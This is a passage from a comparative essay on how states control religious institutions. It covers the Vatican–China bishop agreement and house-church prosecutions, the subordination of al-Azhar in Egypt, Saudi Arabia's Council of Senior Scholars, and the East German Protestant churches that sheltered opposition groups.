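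The record offers considerable support for Zen's argument about control. In November 2022 the Chinese authorities installed a bishop in a Jiangxi diocese that Rome does not recognize. In April 2023 they moved Bishop Shen Bin from Haimen to Shanghai without Rome's consent, and Francis accepted the move three months later. Shanghai chose another bishop, Wu Jianlin, on 28 April 2025, between Francis's death and Leo's election, and Leo approved him that August. Many of the new bishops have held posts in the official bodies. By contrast, Ma Daqin, a Shanghai bishop who announced in 2012 that he was leaving the Patriotic Association, remains confined to a seminary.

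The strength of the pope's veto is harder to judge. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether a pope has ever used it, and repeated approvals could mean that the candidates were acceptable or that Rome saw no point in refusing them. Leo has kept his predecessor's policy. The archbishop of Chongqing, consecrated in September 2026, was the eighth new bishop of his pontificate. Cardiel (2026), in *China Ordains 18th Bishop under Vatican Agreement*, notes that Leo did not appoint all eight.

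The agreement has also not clearly ended the division it was meant to heal. In August 2026, The Catholic Herald's *Bishops consecrated in secret for Underground Church in China* reported that, according to an anonymous underground bishop, Catholics in Fujian had secretly consecrated new bishops since 2018, apparently at least ten. It is unknown whether any pope gave permission. The claim rests on one witness, but it is plausible because Bishop Fan secretly consecrated bishops in 1981. If it is true, Fujian alone gained more than half as many bishops in secret as all of China gained under the agreement.

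### Unregistered churches since October 2025

Zion Church grew too large for the kind of toleration that Reny described. It became one of China's largest house-church networks, and in 2018 the authorities closed its main hall in Beijing after the church refused to install surveillance cameras. It then moved to online services and small groups, which let it spread to many cities. In October 2025, less than a month after the new rules on online preaching, police detained nearly 30 of its pastors and staff, according to ChinaAid's *China lifts bail restrictions on 4 Zion Church members; 8 remain detained* (2026).

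Police first accused them of illegally using information networks, according to the advocacy group CSW's *A year after the Zion 8 were formally arrested, the international community*. The eight who remain in custody now face allegations of fraud or illegal business operations, based on church offerings and religious training. Under the fraud charge, donations to an unlicensed church count as money obtained by deception, so prosecutors can punish its leaders without charging them over their religion. Prosecutors have also used the charge against a 70-year-old pastor in Xi'an, who has been in custody since May 2025. His trial ended on 12 November 2026 without a verdict, according to Christianity Daily's *Elderly Chinese Pastor and Wife Remain Detained Over Allegedly False Fraud Charges* (2026). ChinaAid's *House church leaders in eastern China sentenced to prison over ‘illegal gatherings’*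 (2026) reports another case, in which a court gave three leaders prison terms of up to one year and seven months for organizing services.

Most of this information comes from Christian advocacy groups, which are well placed to learn about arrests but have little reason to report on the many house churches that meet undisturbed. The cases they report show what the authorities are willing to do to a prominent church, but not how often they do it.

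Jin was released on 4 July 2026 and joined his family in the United States. AsiaNews' *Zion Church, Pechino libera il pastore Ezra Jin come gesto per Trump* links his release to President Donald Trump, who had raised the case with Xi Jinping in Beijing less than two months earlier. Prosecutors took the other eight to court in July, but in October they asked for more time to investigate because, according to the church, they did not have enough evidence. On 10 November the authorities lifted bail restrictions on four other members and kept the eight in detention.

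## Al-Azhar and the mosques of Egypt since 1952

The army officers who seized power in Egypt in 1952 could take over an existing religious institution, al-Azhar, whereas China's Communists had to create national associations for the country's Christians. Al-Azhar began in the tenth century as a Shia mosque in Cairo and later became the most prestigious centre of Sunni learning. Sunni Islam has no priesthood, so believers look for guidance to the ulama, scholars trained in Islamic law and texts. A fatwa is a scholar's opinion on a question of Islamic law. Nobody has to obey one, so its influence depends on how far people trust the scholar.

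Endowments had given the ulama some independence. A donor permanently set aside land or buildings, and the income paid for a mosque, a school or a charity. The ulama managed much of this property and did not need a government salary. Darwisheh (2022), in *Islam and State Relations in Egypt*, estimates that endowments held just under a fifth of Egypt's cultivable land by the nineteenth century. Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt from 1805 to 1848, confiscated more than 600,000 acres of it. But donors kept endowing land, and by 1952 the share was back up to 12 per cent, according to Moustafa (2000), in *Conflict and Cooperation between the State and Religious Institutions in Contemporary Egypt*.

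Al-Azhar was never entirely free of Egypt's rulers. Brown (2011), in *Post-Revolutionary Al-Azhar*, explains that a council of senior scholars proposed candidates for grand imam, the head of the institution. The ruler could pick someone else, and occasionally dismissed a grand imam, but was generally somewhat hesitant to interfere.

### Land, courts and Law 103

The officers first sought control of religious funding. Reforms that began in 1952 put endowed land under the Ministry of Endowments, which could then reward cooperative scholars and withhold funds from others. In 1955 the government abolished the religious courts, where ulama had judged marriage, divorce and inheritance cases. Ordinary state courts took over these cases when the religious courts closed at the start of 1956. They still applied religious family law, but the ulama no longer decided what it required.

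Nasser's government turned next to Al-Azhar itself, four years after backing a single trade union federation. On 22 June 1961 the National Assembly passed Law 103. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt* retells an account by Fathi Radwan, a former minister, in which the assembly's speaker, Anwar Sadat, warned members that the revolution had crushed its opponents in 1952 and would do the same to anyone who resisted this law. The account describes the chamber as almost empty, but the absences it lists add up to 179 in an assembly of 600, which then also represented Syria, so fear is a better explanation for the result than low attendance.

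Under Law 103, Egypt's president appointed the grand imam. The law replaced the council of senior scholars with a governing council that included officials from four ministries and three education experts chosen by the government. The Ministry of Endowments gained control of al-Azhar's finances. Al-Azhar had only three colleges, for theology, Islamic law and Arabic, until the law added colleges of medicine, engineering and other secular subjects. The deans of these colleges joined the council, which reduced religious scholars' share of the votes.

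Many scholars objected. Three army officers in succession ran al-Azhar's affairs between 1959 and 1962, one of whom had earlier sought trade union support for the regime. The number of teaching staff fell from 298 in 1959 to 215 in 1963. Committees set up that year to remove opponents of Nasser's programme reduced it to 170 by 1968. There is no list of reasons for the earlier departures, but Moustafa points out that many of the oldest scholars stayed, so retirement cannot explain those departures. Other scholars helped the government because they had long wanted reform or wanted a rival's job.

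The scholars who stayed had far more money. Al-Azhar's annual budget rose from about 1.5 million Egyptian pounds in 1952 to 7 million in 1966. Enrolment doubled, salaries rose, and al-Azhar sent seven times as many missions abroad. In return, its leaders issued fatwas supporting Nasser's land reform. After Sadat became president in 1970, they issued fatwas justifying its reversal, and any Egyptian who remembered the earlier ones could see the change. In 1979 they endorsed Sadat's peace treaty with Israel.

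### Three institutions

Al-Azhar shares official religious work with two other state institutions. It mainly teaches. Besides its university, it runs more than 9,000 schools with over two million students, according to *The Battle Over Al-Azhar* (Brown and Ghanem 2017). It also has a research academy that issues fatwas. Dar al-Ifta, the state fatwa office, dates from 1895 and answers questions from officials and the public under the grand mufti. The Ministry of Endowments runs the mosques and manages endowed property.

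This arrangement gives a president alternatives. Brown describes how the government used the mufti as a counterweight to al-Azhar. He met members of al-Azhar's research academy who regarded Dar al-Ifta as the regime's Islamic lawyer. Bano, in *Regulating religious authority for political gains*, reports on interviews at Dar al-Ifta in 2014. A communications officer had to approve each fatwa before publication, and a researcher said that at most 15 out of 50 were approved, for no clear reason. Most fatwas concern ritual or family life, so the rejections are probably less political than they might seem.

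### Taking over the mosques

Mosques can draw large crowds every Friday without anyone calling a meeting, so they are valuable to any opposition. Egyptian governments first tried to control mosques by absorbing private ones or paying part of their costs. Moustafa gives these figures.

| Year | State mosques | Private mosques | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 3,006 | 14,212 | 17 per cent |
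| 1982 | 6,071 | 26,622 | 19 per cent |
| 1994 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 71 per cent |

For the first twenty years the state barely kept up with the growth of private mosques. It doubled the number of its own, but for every mosque it added, there were four more private ones. The government subsidized 7,160 private mosques in 1982, up from 999 in 1962. The figures for 1994 need more caution because they are round numbers from a magazine interview with the minister, and they imply that the total number of mosques more than doubled in twelve years. The state certainly took over many mosques under Hosni Mubarak, sometimes provoking riots, but part of the increase may come from a change in how mosques were counted.

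Sadat's government then began licensing preachers in the 1970s through district committees of officials from the ministry, al-Azhar and the education service. The committees screened candidates for radical views, licensed those who passed and assigned each one to a mosque. Later rules required preachers in private mosques to get licences as well. Another committee sent out a list of acceptable sermon topics every three months. In 1994 the minister estimated that about 20 preachers a week received some penalty.

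Controls became much stricter after July 2013, when the army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's largest Islamist movement. *Egypt's al-Azhar Steps Forward* (Morsy and Brown 2013) describes how the new minister, Mohamed Mokhtar Gomaa, restricted preaching to people with al-Azhar qualifications, closed mosques smaller than 80 square metres, and revoked thousands of licences. Bano puts the number at about 55,000. A law of June 2014 made it a crime to preach without permission. The ministry also began to set a single topic for each Friday's sermon that year, and in 2016 it ordered every preacher to read out the same text.

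Enforcement was patchy. For *Official Islam in the Arab World* (2017), Brown talked to Egyptian imams and officials between 2014 and 2016. Even supporters of the campaign admitted that the ministry had too few people to staff and monitor every mosque, and opponents of the regime were still preaching in some. Several imams said the firmest instructions they received were about sermon length. But one imam was near tears as he described how closely officials watched him. Another said that supporting the 2014 constitution did not count as political, but opposing it did.

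Licensing preachers probably matters more than scripting their sermons. Officials who can end a preacher's career do not need to hear every sermon, because preachers who are unsure of the limits have good reason to stay well within them. Soviet commissioners likewise did not need to attend every service.

### What dependence gave the scholars

Egypt's rulers expected Law 103 to give them control of religious life. Zeghal, in *Religion and Politics in Egypt* (1999), argues that it also helped to bring the ulama back into politics. In 1992 and 1993 she interviewed 35 al-Azhar-educated men in Cairo who held a wide range of jobs. The state had paid for a huge expansion of al-Azhar's schools, and their graduates worked as teachers and preachers across the country. Many of these men were on the edges of the institution, where its leaders had little control over them, and some moved towards the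 Islamists. They criticized official fatwas while keeping the prestige of an al-Azhar training.

Omar Abdel-Rahman was an extreme example of a scholar at the edges of al-Azhar. He earned a doctorate there, became the spiritual guide of a militant group, and at his trial in Egypt justified the 1981 killing of Sadat on religious grounds. Most scholars at the edges were nothing like him. In 1987, for example, some ulama tried to open a private centre for religious studies inside al-Azhar, and the government stopped them at once.

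In Moustafa's account of al-Azhar's leadership, the government put al-Azhar scholars on television after Sadat's assassination to debate imprisoned militants. The prisoners rejected or mocked them, and the government had to turn to the Muslim Brotherhood for help. When a new wave of violence began in 1992, Mubarak needed religious scholars the public would believe, and the public was more likely to believe those who sometimes defied him. The militants also threatened al-Azhar, since they denied that Muslims needed its ulama to interpret scripture. The grand imam, Jad al-Haq, could therefore condemn the militants wholeheartedly and still oppose the government on other subjects.

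Jad al-Haq repeatedly opposed the government. After an American broadcaster filmed female genital cutting and the government condemned the practice, he issued a fatwa defending it. In 1994 al-Azhar attacked the draft programme of a United Nations population conference that Mubarak was proudly hosting in Cairo. In February of that year the State Council, which rules on administrative law, decided that al-Azhar's view of the Islamic content of films and recordings was binding on the Ministry of Culture.

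The timing fits Moustafa's argument that the government's need for approval gave al-Azhar bargaining power. He considers the objection that its scholars would never have compromised on sex and the family anyway, and answers it mainly with the censorship ruling. That ruling is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it came from a body that included Islamist sympathizers and it went against Mubarak's own policy, so it was hardly a concession Mubarak had agreed to. Moustafa's stronger evidence is that Mubarak tolerated so much public opposition from an institution he funded.

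Al-Azhar's greater freedom did not make other Egyptians freer. In 1992 radical scholars there declared the secular writer Farag Foda an apostate (someone who has abandoned Islam), and gunmen killed him two weeks later. Muhammad al-Ghazali, a prominent member of al-Azhar's research academy, testified at the murder trial that others had the right to execute apostates if the state failed to.

Jad al-Haq died in March 1996. Within two weeks Mubarak replaced him with the grand mufti, Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, who agreed with the government on genital cutting, the population conference and bank interest. Al-Azhar's most outspoken scholars belonged to the Ulama Front, an association the government banned in 1998. The bargaining power that Moustafa describes had thus depended heavily on Jad al-Haq. Because a grand imam served in effect for life, Law 103 gave a president great influence when the post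 fell vacant but much less at other times.

Moustafa also thinks that state control of religion was perhaps the most important cause of the revival of militant groups, and he shows that it was among their main complaints. It is harder to show that there would have been fewer militants without state control, since poverty, Egypt's defeat by Israel in 1967 and Sadat's early encouragement of Islamist students may all have contributed.

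### Al-Tayeb and the presidents

When Tantawi died in 2010, Mubarak appointed Ahmed al-Tayeb, another former mufti, who sat on the ruling party's policy committee. Mubarak fell in February 2011, and young al-Azhar graduates and students staged sit-ins to demand the removal of the old party's men, including al-Tayeb. He responded by appointing a panel to draft a new law.

The generals then governing Egypt issued the new law by decree in January 2012. According to Dialogue Across Borders, it came four days before the first session of a newly elected parliament, in which the Muslim Brotherhood and its allies had a majority. The decree amended Law 103 and restored a body of senior scholars with the power to elect the grand imam and nominate the mufti. Al-Tayeb chose its first members. The Brotherhood had called for such a reform for years but now protested against it. The generals evidently freed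 al-Azhar from presidential control because they expected to lose the presidency. But they gave it no income of its own, so it still depended on the government for money.

Al-Tayeb appeared beside General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi on 3 July 2013 when Sisi announced Morsi's removal. Al-Tayeb described his decision as the less bitter of two choices. In August, security forces killed more than 800 people at a protest camp in Cairo. Al-Tayeb, who had called for a peaceful solution, left the capital, which some observers took as a silent protest.

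Sisi became president in 2014 and soon clashed with al-Tayeb. In a speech at al-Azhar in early 2015, he told the scholars to "renew religious discourse." Al-Tayeb adopted the phrase but said al-Azhar's experts were already doing this and needed no outside direction. When the ministry tried to impose its written sermon in 2016, al-Tayeb had the senior scholars reject it. He then went to see Sisi and returned with enough support to make the minister back down and the text optional. The next year Sisi proposed to stop recognizing divorces that a husband merely pronounces aloud, but the senior scholars insisted that they were valid.

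In the spring of 2017 a member of parliament who supported Sisi introduced a bill to limit the grand imam to twelve years in office, create a procedure for removing him, and add outsiders to the body of senior scholars. So many members objected that the bill was dropped before parliament discussed it. Egypt's judges had just lost a similar fight over senior appointments. Brown and Ghanem attribute the difference to al-Azhar's schools and its many graduates in state jobs, which Law 103 had helped to multiply. Al-Tayeb also made concessions, such as immediately dismissing the president of al-Azhar University after he implied that a well-known critic was an apostate.

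A later bill would have made Dar al-Ifta administratively and financially autonomous. Al-Azhar told parliament that the bill violated the constitution (Gulf News, *Sunni Muslim world's most prestigious religious institution refutes articles of draft law*), and parliament shelved it in 2020. Sisi found another way to influence the office in 2021, when he extended the serving mufti's term by decree.

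Amasha (2023), in *Ideals and Interests in Intellectuals' Political Deliberations*, calls al-Tayeb's method negotiation without confrontation, and contrasts it with the submissiveness of Ali Gomaa, a former grand mufti. This describes the disputes well. Al-Tayeb won on sermons, divorce and appointments, all matters in which the ulama claim special expertise, but none of his victories gave the regime's opponents access to the pulpit.

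### The fatwa law of 2025

In 2025 parliament considered a bill on who may issue fatwas. The original draft gave a role to the Ministry of Endowments, and al-Azhar objected. Ali Gomaa defended the draft, and parliament's religious affairs committee sided with him. Al Manassa reports that the speaker then stepped in to calm the dispute, and the ministry gave up part of the authority it had claimed. The law passed in May gives al-Azhar the final say when official fatwas conflict, according to CairoScene's *Egypt Passes Law Giving Al-Azhar Final Say on Contradicting Fatwa*.

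The argument was over how state institutions would divide the work of issuing fatwas, and independent scholars stood to lose under either version. Anyone who issues fatwas without a license now risks up to six months in prison. The state will struggle to enforce this because Egyptians can consult scholars abroad through satellite television and the internet, and it cannot make them trust official answers.

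At the start of 2026 al-Azhar's leaders had more legal independence than at any time since 1961, though the government still funded the institution and the ministry still ran the mosques. Under the 2012 rules, the senior scholars choose the successor to al-Tayeb, who was born in the 1940s. He has been so cautious about adding to their number that by 2017 they were dying faster than he replaced them. A small group of old men may be loyal to his wishes, but a president would also have fewer people to win over.

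## Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars since 1971

Unlike al-Azhar, Saudi Arabia's highest religious body, the Council of Senior Scholars, has never been independent. King Faisal created it by decree. The king appoints the scholars who sit on it, and the state pays them.

### From a family alliance to a salaried council

The alliance behind the Council dates from 1744. Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab, a preacher in central Arabia, wanted to rid Islam of practices he considered corrupt, such as the veneration of tombs. Outsiders call his followers Wahhabis. He declared the rule of a local prince, Muhammad ibn Saud, religiously legitimate. In return, the prince gave him and his followers a monopoly over religious matters, according to a 2017 article by Raihan Ismail for Oasis. The two families also intermarried, and the preacher's descendants, the Al al-Sheikh, long dominated the senior religious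 posts.

By the 1960s one of those descendants, Grand Mufti Muhammad ibn Ibrahim, supervised the courts, the girls' schools and the issuing of fatwas. When he died in 1969, King Faisal left the office empty and divided up its powers. *Saudi Salafi Clerics Under MBS* (Ismail, 2023) describes how the king set up a Ministry of Justice in 1970 under a scholar who reported to him. He created the Council a year later. Some historians think this reorganization put the scholars under state control, others that it kept them relevant as the country modernized. Both views seem right, since the scholars gained offices and budgets but lost a leader powerful enough to refuse the king.

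Sources disagree about when the Council began. Fatwa-Online's *The Permanent Committee for Islaamic Research and Verdicts* dates the founding decree to 8 Rajab 1391 in the Islamic calendar, or 29 August 1971. Some reference works give 1972, and Yasmine Farouk and Nathan Brown, in their chapter of Wehrey's *Islamic Institutions in Arab States* (2021), give the 1960s. If the decree's Islamic date is correct, both 1972 and the 1960s are wrong.

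Al-Atawneh and Abdulaev's *Hayʾat Kibār al-ʿUlamāʾ* (2023) reports that the decree named 17 members but fixed neither their number nor their term. It let the king appoint and dismiss members at will and gave his questions priority. Arab News' *Fahd inducts four to Islamic council* (2001) reported a later decree that set the size at 11 to 21 members and the term at four years, renewable only by the king. Members also have a salary and a post to lose, which fits Richard Nielsen's finding that clerics with blocked academic careers were more likely to turn to jihadism.

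The founding decree also created a permanent committee of Council members that prepares research for the Council and answers the public's questions about belief, worship and social life. The Council mostly considers matters the state refers to it. King Fahd restored the office of grand mufti in 1993, and its holder heads both bodies.

### The Grand Mosque, 1979

On 20 November 1979, several hundred armed men led by Juhayman al-Utaybi seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, Islam's holiest shrine, and proclaimed one of themselves the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. Juhayman's group came from the same religious tradition as the state's scholars, and had earlier smashed female mannequins in shop windows to "purify" the streets.

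Islamic law forbids fighting in the sanctuary, so King Khalid needed religious permission to send in troops. According to Country Studies' *The Ulama*, members of the Council signed a fatwa that approved the use of force. They relied on a Quranic verse that allows believers to fight there if others attack them first. They also wanted the army to call on the rebels to surrender before attacking. The army needed two weeks to retake the mosque, and hundreds of people died.

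In the following years Khalid gave the religious establishment more power over education and sidelined liberal intellectuals. The religious police, who enforced dress codes and the separation of the sexes, grew rapidly. The government thus adopted some of what the defeated rebels had wanted. The journalist Yaroslav Trofimov's *The Siege of Mecca* (2007) describes an explicit bargain in which the scholars demanded stricter policies in return for their signatures. That is plausible, but Iran's revolution earlier in 1979 had also made the Saudi rulers anxious to look pious, and they had the oil money to fund these policies.

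Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who has dominated the government since 2017, blames the events of 1979 for Saudi conservatism and says he is returning the country to an earlier, moderate Islam. Ismail accepts that social reform was under way before the siege but considers the crown prince's account exaggerated. Saudi clerics denounced Iran's revolution as un-Islamic rather than copying it, as the crown prince has suggested they did. Farouk and Brown point out that dating the religious restrictions to 1979 is also convenient, because it makes them look like a political mistake that a ruler can correct without attacking the tradition itself.

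### Foreign troops and the Awakening

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, King Fahd invited American forces into the kingdom. Many Saudis thought non-Muslim soldiers violated holy land, but the Council approved the decision within days. Abdulaziz ibn Baz, the most respected of the state's scholars, justified it as the lesser of two evils.

Unlike the 1979 fatwa, which condemned a small armed sect, this one divided the scholars. The opposition came mainly from the Sahwa, or Awakening, a movement of preachers and academics that had emerged in the 1960s to resist the spread of Western-style institutions. Its best-known preachers, Salman al-Awda and Safar al-Hawali, circulated their sermons on cassette. They appealed to the doctrine of loyalty and disavowal, under which a Muslim must be loyal to God and reject unbelief.

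The critics could cite the Wahhabis' own history. In the nineteenth century a Saudi prince asked for help against his brother from the Ottomans, whom Wahhabi scholars regarded as unbelievers. When one scholar approved, another, Hamad ibn Atiq, declared him an unbeliever. The state's scholars have since tried to confine the doctrine to social matters, such as not celebrating other religions' holidays. Country Studies concludes that the approval of 1990 "defused" public concern. It probably reassured many people, but two years of petitions followed.

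In May 1991 some 400 scholars and preachers signed a letter asking the king for an independent consultative assembly, fairer courts and action against corruption. The Council objected mainly to the letter's publication, because in Wahhabi tradition scholars advise the ruler in private. A longer Memorandum of Advice, with more than 100 signatures, followed in the summer of 1992. It criticized government policy in detail and complained that the state's scholars had become too subservient.

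The Council condemned the memorandum that September, but seven members did not sign the condemnation. In December Fahd retired all seven, officially because of poor health. Some may really have been ill, but by retiring the whole group at once, Fahd showed the other members that they could lose their seats for staying silent. Country Studies dates the critics' letter to December and mentions only "several" dismissals, so it probably conflates the two events.

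Al-Awda and al-Hawali went to prison in 1994. The state released them in the late 1990s and won them over, which Ismail thinks left a gap for more dangerous critics. Scholars such as Nasir al-Fahd and Ali al-Khudayr, who called for violence against the state, became the new voices of religious opposition. The authorities arrested both in 2003, as a wave of jihadist attacks began in the kingdom. Al-Awda then publicly sided with the government against the militants. Co-opting him was therefore useful to the state, but it could not win over his former audience.

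### The fatwa decree of 2010

By 2010 Saudis could get fatwas from websites, satellite television and radio as well as from the permanent committee. That August King Abdullah ordered the grand mufti to ensure that only Council members and other approved scholars issued fatwas. Scholars could still answer personal questions about matters such as worship, but only in private. Christopher Boucek notes in *Saudi Fatwa Restrictions and the State-Clerical Relationship* (Carnegie Endowment, 2010) that similar limits had existed since at least 2005 but officials had seldom enforced them.

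This time the authorities enforced the decree. The Ministry of Islamic Affairs told preachers to explain it in their Friday sermons, and a new committee opened offices around the country to vet fatwas. The telecommunications regulator warned websites that broke the rule and blocked three of them in September. Al-Awda closed the fatwa section of his site before anyone ordered him to. Even an adviser to the royal court, Abdel Mohsin al-Obeikan, lost his radio programme because he did not sit on the Council.

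The decree was meant to suppress "strange or obsolete views", but enforcement depended more on a scholar's standing than on his opinions. The head of the new committee, Saleh al-Luhaidan, had caused an international scandal in 2008 with a fatwa that seemed to permit the execution of television station owners. Abdul Rahman al-Barrak, a revered hardliner with no government post, had written that people who supported the free mixing of men and women should recant or die. He kept issuing fatwas, and Boucek thinks the state left him alone because he was prominent and independent.

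The monopoly also did not guarantee rulings that suited the government. Youssef al-Ahmed, one of the scholars whom officials reprimanded, had condemned a supermarket for hiring women as cashiers. That autumn the permanent committee itself ruled against women working as cashiers. The government later opened more shop jobs to women anyway.

The Council was more reliable in March 2011, when it declared demonstrations un-Islamic after activists called for protests like those in Egypt. Later that month, Abdullah announced new money for religious institutions and told the media not to criticize the senior scholars.

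### Losing the streets and the argument

In April 2016 the government took away the religious police's power to arrest people, and the force soon almost disappeared from public life. The government later allowed concerts and cinemas. In September 2017 the authorities detained dozens of clerics, writers and activists, including al-Awda, who had just welcomed a possible end to a dispute with Qatar. They detained al-Hawali in 2018.

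Conservatism alone does not explain these arrests. Al-Awda held fairly liberal views on women and minorities, and Ismail attributes his imprisonment to his calls for political reform. The police also jailed Abd al-Aziz al-Fawzan, a loyalist who had attacked the Muslim Brotherhood, and some Saudi observers blamed his links to the previous crown prince. Other preachers recanted, including Aaidh al-Qarni, who went on television in 2019 to criticize his own past in the Sahwa and endorse the crown prince's moderate Islam.

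The Council's best-known reversal concerned women drivers. King Salman announced on 26 September 2017 that women would be allowed to drive from June 2018, and by the next day Saudi media had reported the Council's support. Its secretary-general, Fahad al-Majid, said that the Council had never published a ruling on women driving and that the decision belonged to the country's rulers. The Council as a body may never have published such a ruling, but Ibn Baz had issued a fatwa against women driving in 1990, after 47 women drove through Riyadh in protest, and establishment clerics had overwhelmingly supported the ban ever since. The grand mufti, Abdulaziz Al al-Sheikh, argued that driving had never been a sin in itself and that scholars had only feared what it might lead to.

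Salman also brought back al-Luhaidan and Saad al-Shethri, opponents of reform whom Abdullah had dismissed. Farouk and Brown suggest that keeping such men in office helps the state control their followers, and that making them reverse themselves in public damages their credibility more than replacing them would. But a scholar whom nobody believes can no longer help the state control his followers. In October 2020 the king also appointed the attorney general to the council, apparently more for his office than for his learning.

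In 2022 the government introduced a national holiday that dates the first Saudi state to 1727, 17 years before the pact with Ibn Abd al-Wahhab. The preacher therefore now has no part in the official account of the state's founding.

### Rubber stamp, partner or lobby?

Boucek comes close to calling the Council a rubber stamp. He says the government rarely consults the scholars while making a decision and asks for their approval afterwards, and that the Council usually expresses disagreement by staying silent. He describes Abdullah's dismissal of a member in 2009 for publicly opposing government policy as the first of its kind, though the seven members removed in 1992 had lost their seats for much less.

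Ismail argues that the religious establishment "was never a mere instrument of the state". Its scholars used their own tradition to decide which changes they could justify, and rulers sometimes had to bargain with them. Saudi women competed in the 2012 Olympics only after weeks of such bargaining. Nabil Mouline's history of the Saudi clergy, reviewed in the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer's *Les clercs de l'islam*, treats them as a national corps distinct from the Muslim Brotherhood and other Islamist movements. A corps like this has its own interests to defend, such as jobs for its graduates and control of the courts.

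Published fatwas are the best evidence of what the scholars wanted for themselves. *Wahhābī Islam Facing the Challenges of Modernity* (Al-Atawneh 2010) examines how the official muftis applied Wahhabi doctrine to a changing society between 1971 and 1999. David Commins, whose work Ismail summarizes, finds that the fatwa bodies held firm on the separation of the sexes and public morals but were flexible about the media and medicine. In 1982, for example, the Council permitted organ transplants. The legal scholar Frank Vogel found a similar division in the law, where the scholars resisted the state over civil law but largely agreed with it about crime. Both patterns suggest that the scholars did not simply approve whatever the state wanted.

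However, published fatwas leave out the questions that kings chose not to ask and any refusals the scholars gave in private, so this evidence could make the scholars look more or less obliging than they were.

The Council gave the king the religious backing he needed on war and internal security in 1979, 1990 and 2011. It also had real influence over policy on women and public morals for decades, and the ban on women driving lasted until 2018 although no written law required it. That influence depended on the king being willing to defer to the Council. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman stopped deferring, and the Council had no money, elected base or independent courts with which to resist him. State legislation is also replacing the scholars' judgement in areas such as family law.

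The Council has kept some authority over doctrine. In early 2023 Saleh al-Maghamsi, a preacher close to the crown prince, called for a new school of Islamic law, and the Council rejected the idea. Rejecting it took some independence, though the crown prince has never tried to replace the Wahhabi tradition and may not have minded the decision.

### A new grand mufti

Grand Mufti Abdulaziz Al al-Sheikh died on 23 September 2025. A month later the king replaced him with Saleh al-Fawzan, a long-serving Council member, on the crown prince's recommendation and with the rank of minister, according to Saudi Gazette's *Sheikh Saleh Al-Fawzan named Grand Mufti of Saudi Arabia* (2025). Al-Fawzan was 90. AFP's *Saudi names conservative grand mufti despite sweeping social change* (2025) notes his controversial remarks about child marriage and Shia Muslims. L'Orient Today's *Saudi Arabia appoints its new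 grand mufti, Sheikh Saleh al-Fawzan* (2025) calls him a classic Wahhabi figure aligned with the authorities. His appointment fits the policy of keeping respected conservatives in office while deciding social questions without them, though it looks odd for a ruler who promises moderation.

Under al-Fawzan the Council still works mainly on request. The agenda for its 99th session, held in Taif in August 2026, came from the leadership, government bodies and the fatwa committee, according to Akhbaar24 (2026). The Council has averaged slightly under two sessions a year since 1971. The newspaper Okaz (2026) reported that in September al-Majid described the Council's task as strengthening "intellectual security" and countering extremism.

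Later that month, as Yemen's Iran-backed Houthis stepped up their attacks on Saudi cities and oil facilities, al-Fawzan told soldiers that defending the country was one of the greatest duties. Naharnet's *Top religious figure urges Saudi troops to be ready* (2026) describes this as a rare intervention by a man who traditionally avoids politics. He was not asking Saudis to accept something their religion seemed to forbid, as the scholars had in their fatwas of 1979 and 1990, so he put much less of their credibility at risk.

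## Licensed churches that sheltered opposition in East Germany and Poland

The Protestant churches of East Germany and the Catholic Church in Poland needed a communist state's permission to work openly. Unlike Saudi Arabia's senior scholars, who owe their posts and salaries to the king, these churches chose their own leaders and raised much of their money from sources other than the state. In both countries they came to shelter opponents of the government, including many nonbelievers.

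Communist officials in Europe, like those in China, had reason to prefer legal churches to secret ones, which were harder to watch, as Kapaló and Povedák (2022) note in *Reframing the religious underground*. But legal churches also had much that an opposition needed. In East Germany, organizers had to notify the police of most public meetings, but not of church services. Parishes had halls and duplicating machines, and could print material for internal church use without a state licence. Pastors worked for the church, so no state employer could dismiss them. Partner parishes in West Germany supplied money, visitors and a way to reach journalists.

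### "Church in socialism"

In 1969 East Germany's Protestant churches left the organization they shared with the West German churches and formed their own federation. From 1971 its leaders called it a "church in socialism", a phrase that suited both church and state because it could mean that the church supported socialism or only that it was in a socialist country.

In May 1977 the church leaders proposed judging what the phrase meant by whether citizens could live fully as Christians and expect their children to do the same. In their report, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Protestant Compromise with the East German State* (1977), they complained that teachers warned parents against religious instruction and that young Christians had little chance of getting important posts. The leaders also admitted that ordinary members tended to mistrust their search for common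 ground with the state.

On 6 March 1978 the Party leader, Erich Honecker, received Bishop Albrecht Schönherr, who chaired the federation's leadership. According to Oestreicher's *Postscript*, Honecker promised young Christians equal access to higher education, gave the churches time on radio and television, and allowed them to build about 50 churches in new towns and suburbs. West German churches would pay for most of the building, which brought the state hard currency. Until then the government had treated the Christian Democratic Union, a pro-communist party, as the voice of East Germany's Christians. Its chairman was not at the meeting, and Honecker briefed him a few days later. The government had in effect bypassed the Christian Democratic Union because it needed to deal with the federation, which Christians trusted.

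Some Protestants feared they would end up with something close to a state church, as in Romania. Albrecht-Birkner (2018) notes that forty years later people still disagreed over whether the meeting had begun a period of greater freedom or of dangerous closeness to the state. The concessions did not extend to defence policy. That September the government introduced compulsory military instruction in schools over the churches' objections, which gave young people a new reason to join church peace groups.

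### The groups

In February 1982 young people in Dresden called for an unauthorized gathering on the anniversary of the city's wartime bombing. The church moved it indoors to the Kreuzkirche, which protected the participants from arrest but also took them off the street. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of secret police records, the audience filled all 3,500 seats and the aisles.

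By June 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, counted about 160 opposition groups, almost all inside the Protestant churches or dependent on church facilities. *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition* (German History in Documents and Images, 1989) lists 35 peace circles, 39 ecological groups, 23 groups that worked on both subjects, and smaller numbers concerned with human rights, women or conscientious objection. Their members ranged from devout Christians to atheists. The groups had about 2,500 participants, including occasional ones, in a country of over 16 million. The Stasi classed about 600 as leaders and only 60 as the hard core. It conceded that whenever a group dissolved, a new one took its place.

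The groups had more influence than one would expect from these numbers. In November 1987 the Stasi raided an environmental library in the parish house of East Berlin's Zion Church, where activists printed unlicensed newsletters. Supporters held vigils in the church, Western television covered the vigils, and the authorities released the people they had arrested. In May 1989 church-based groups monitored the vote count in local elections and showed that officials had falsified the results.

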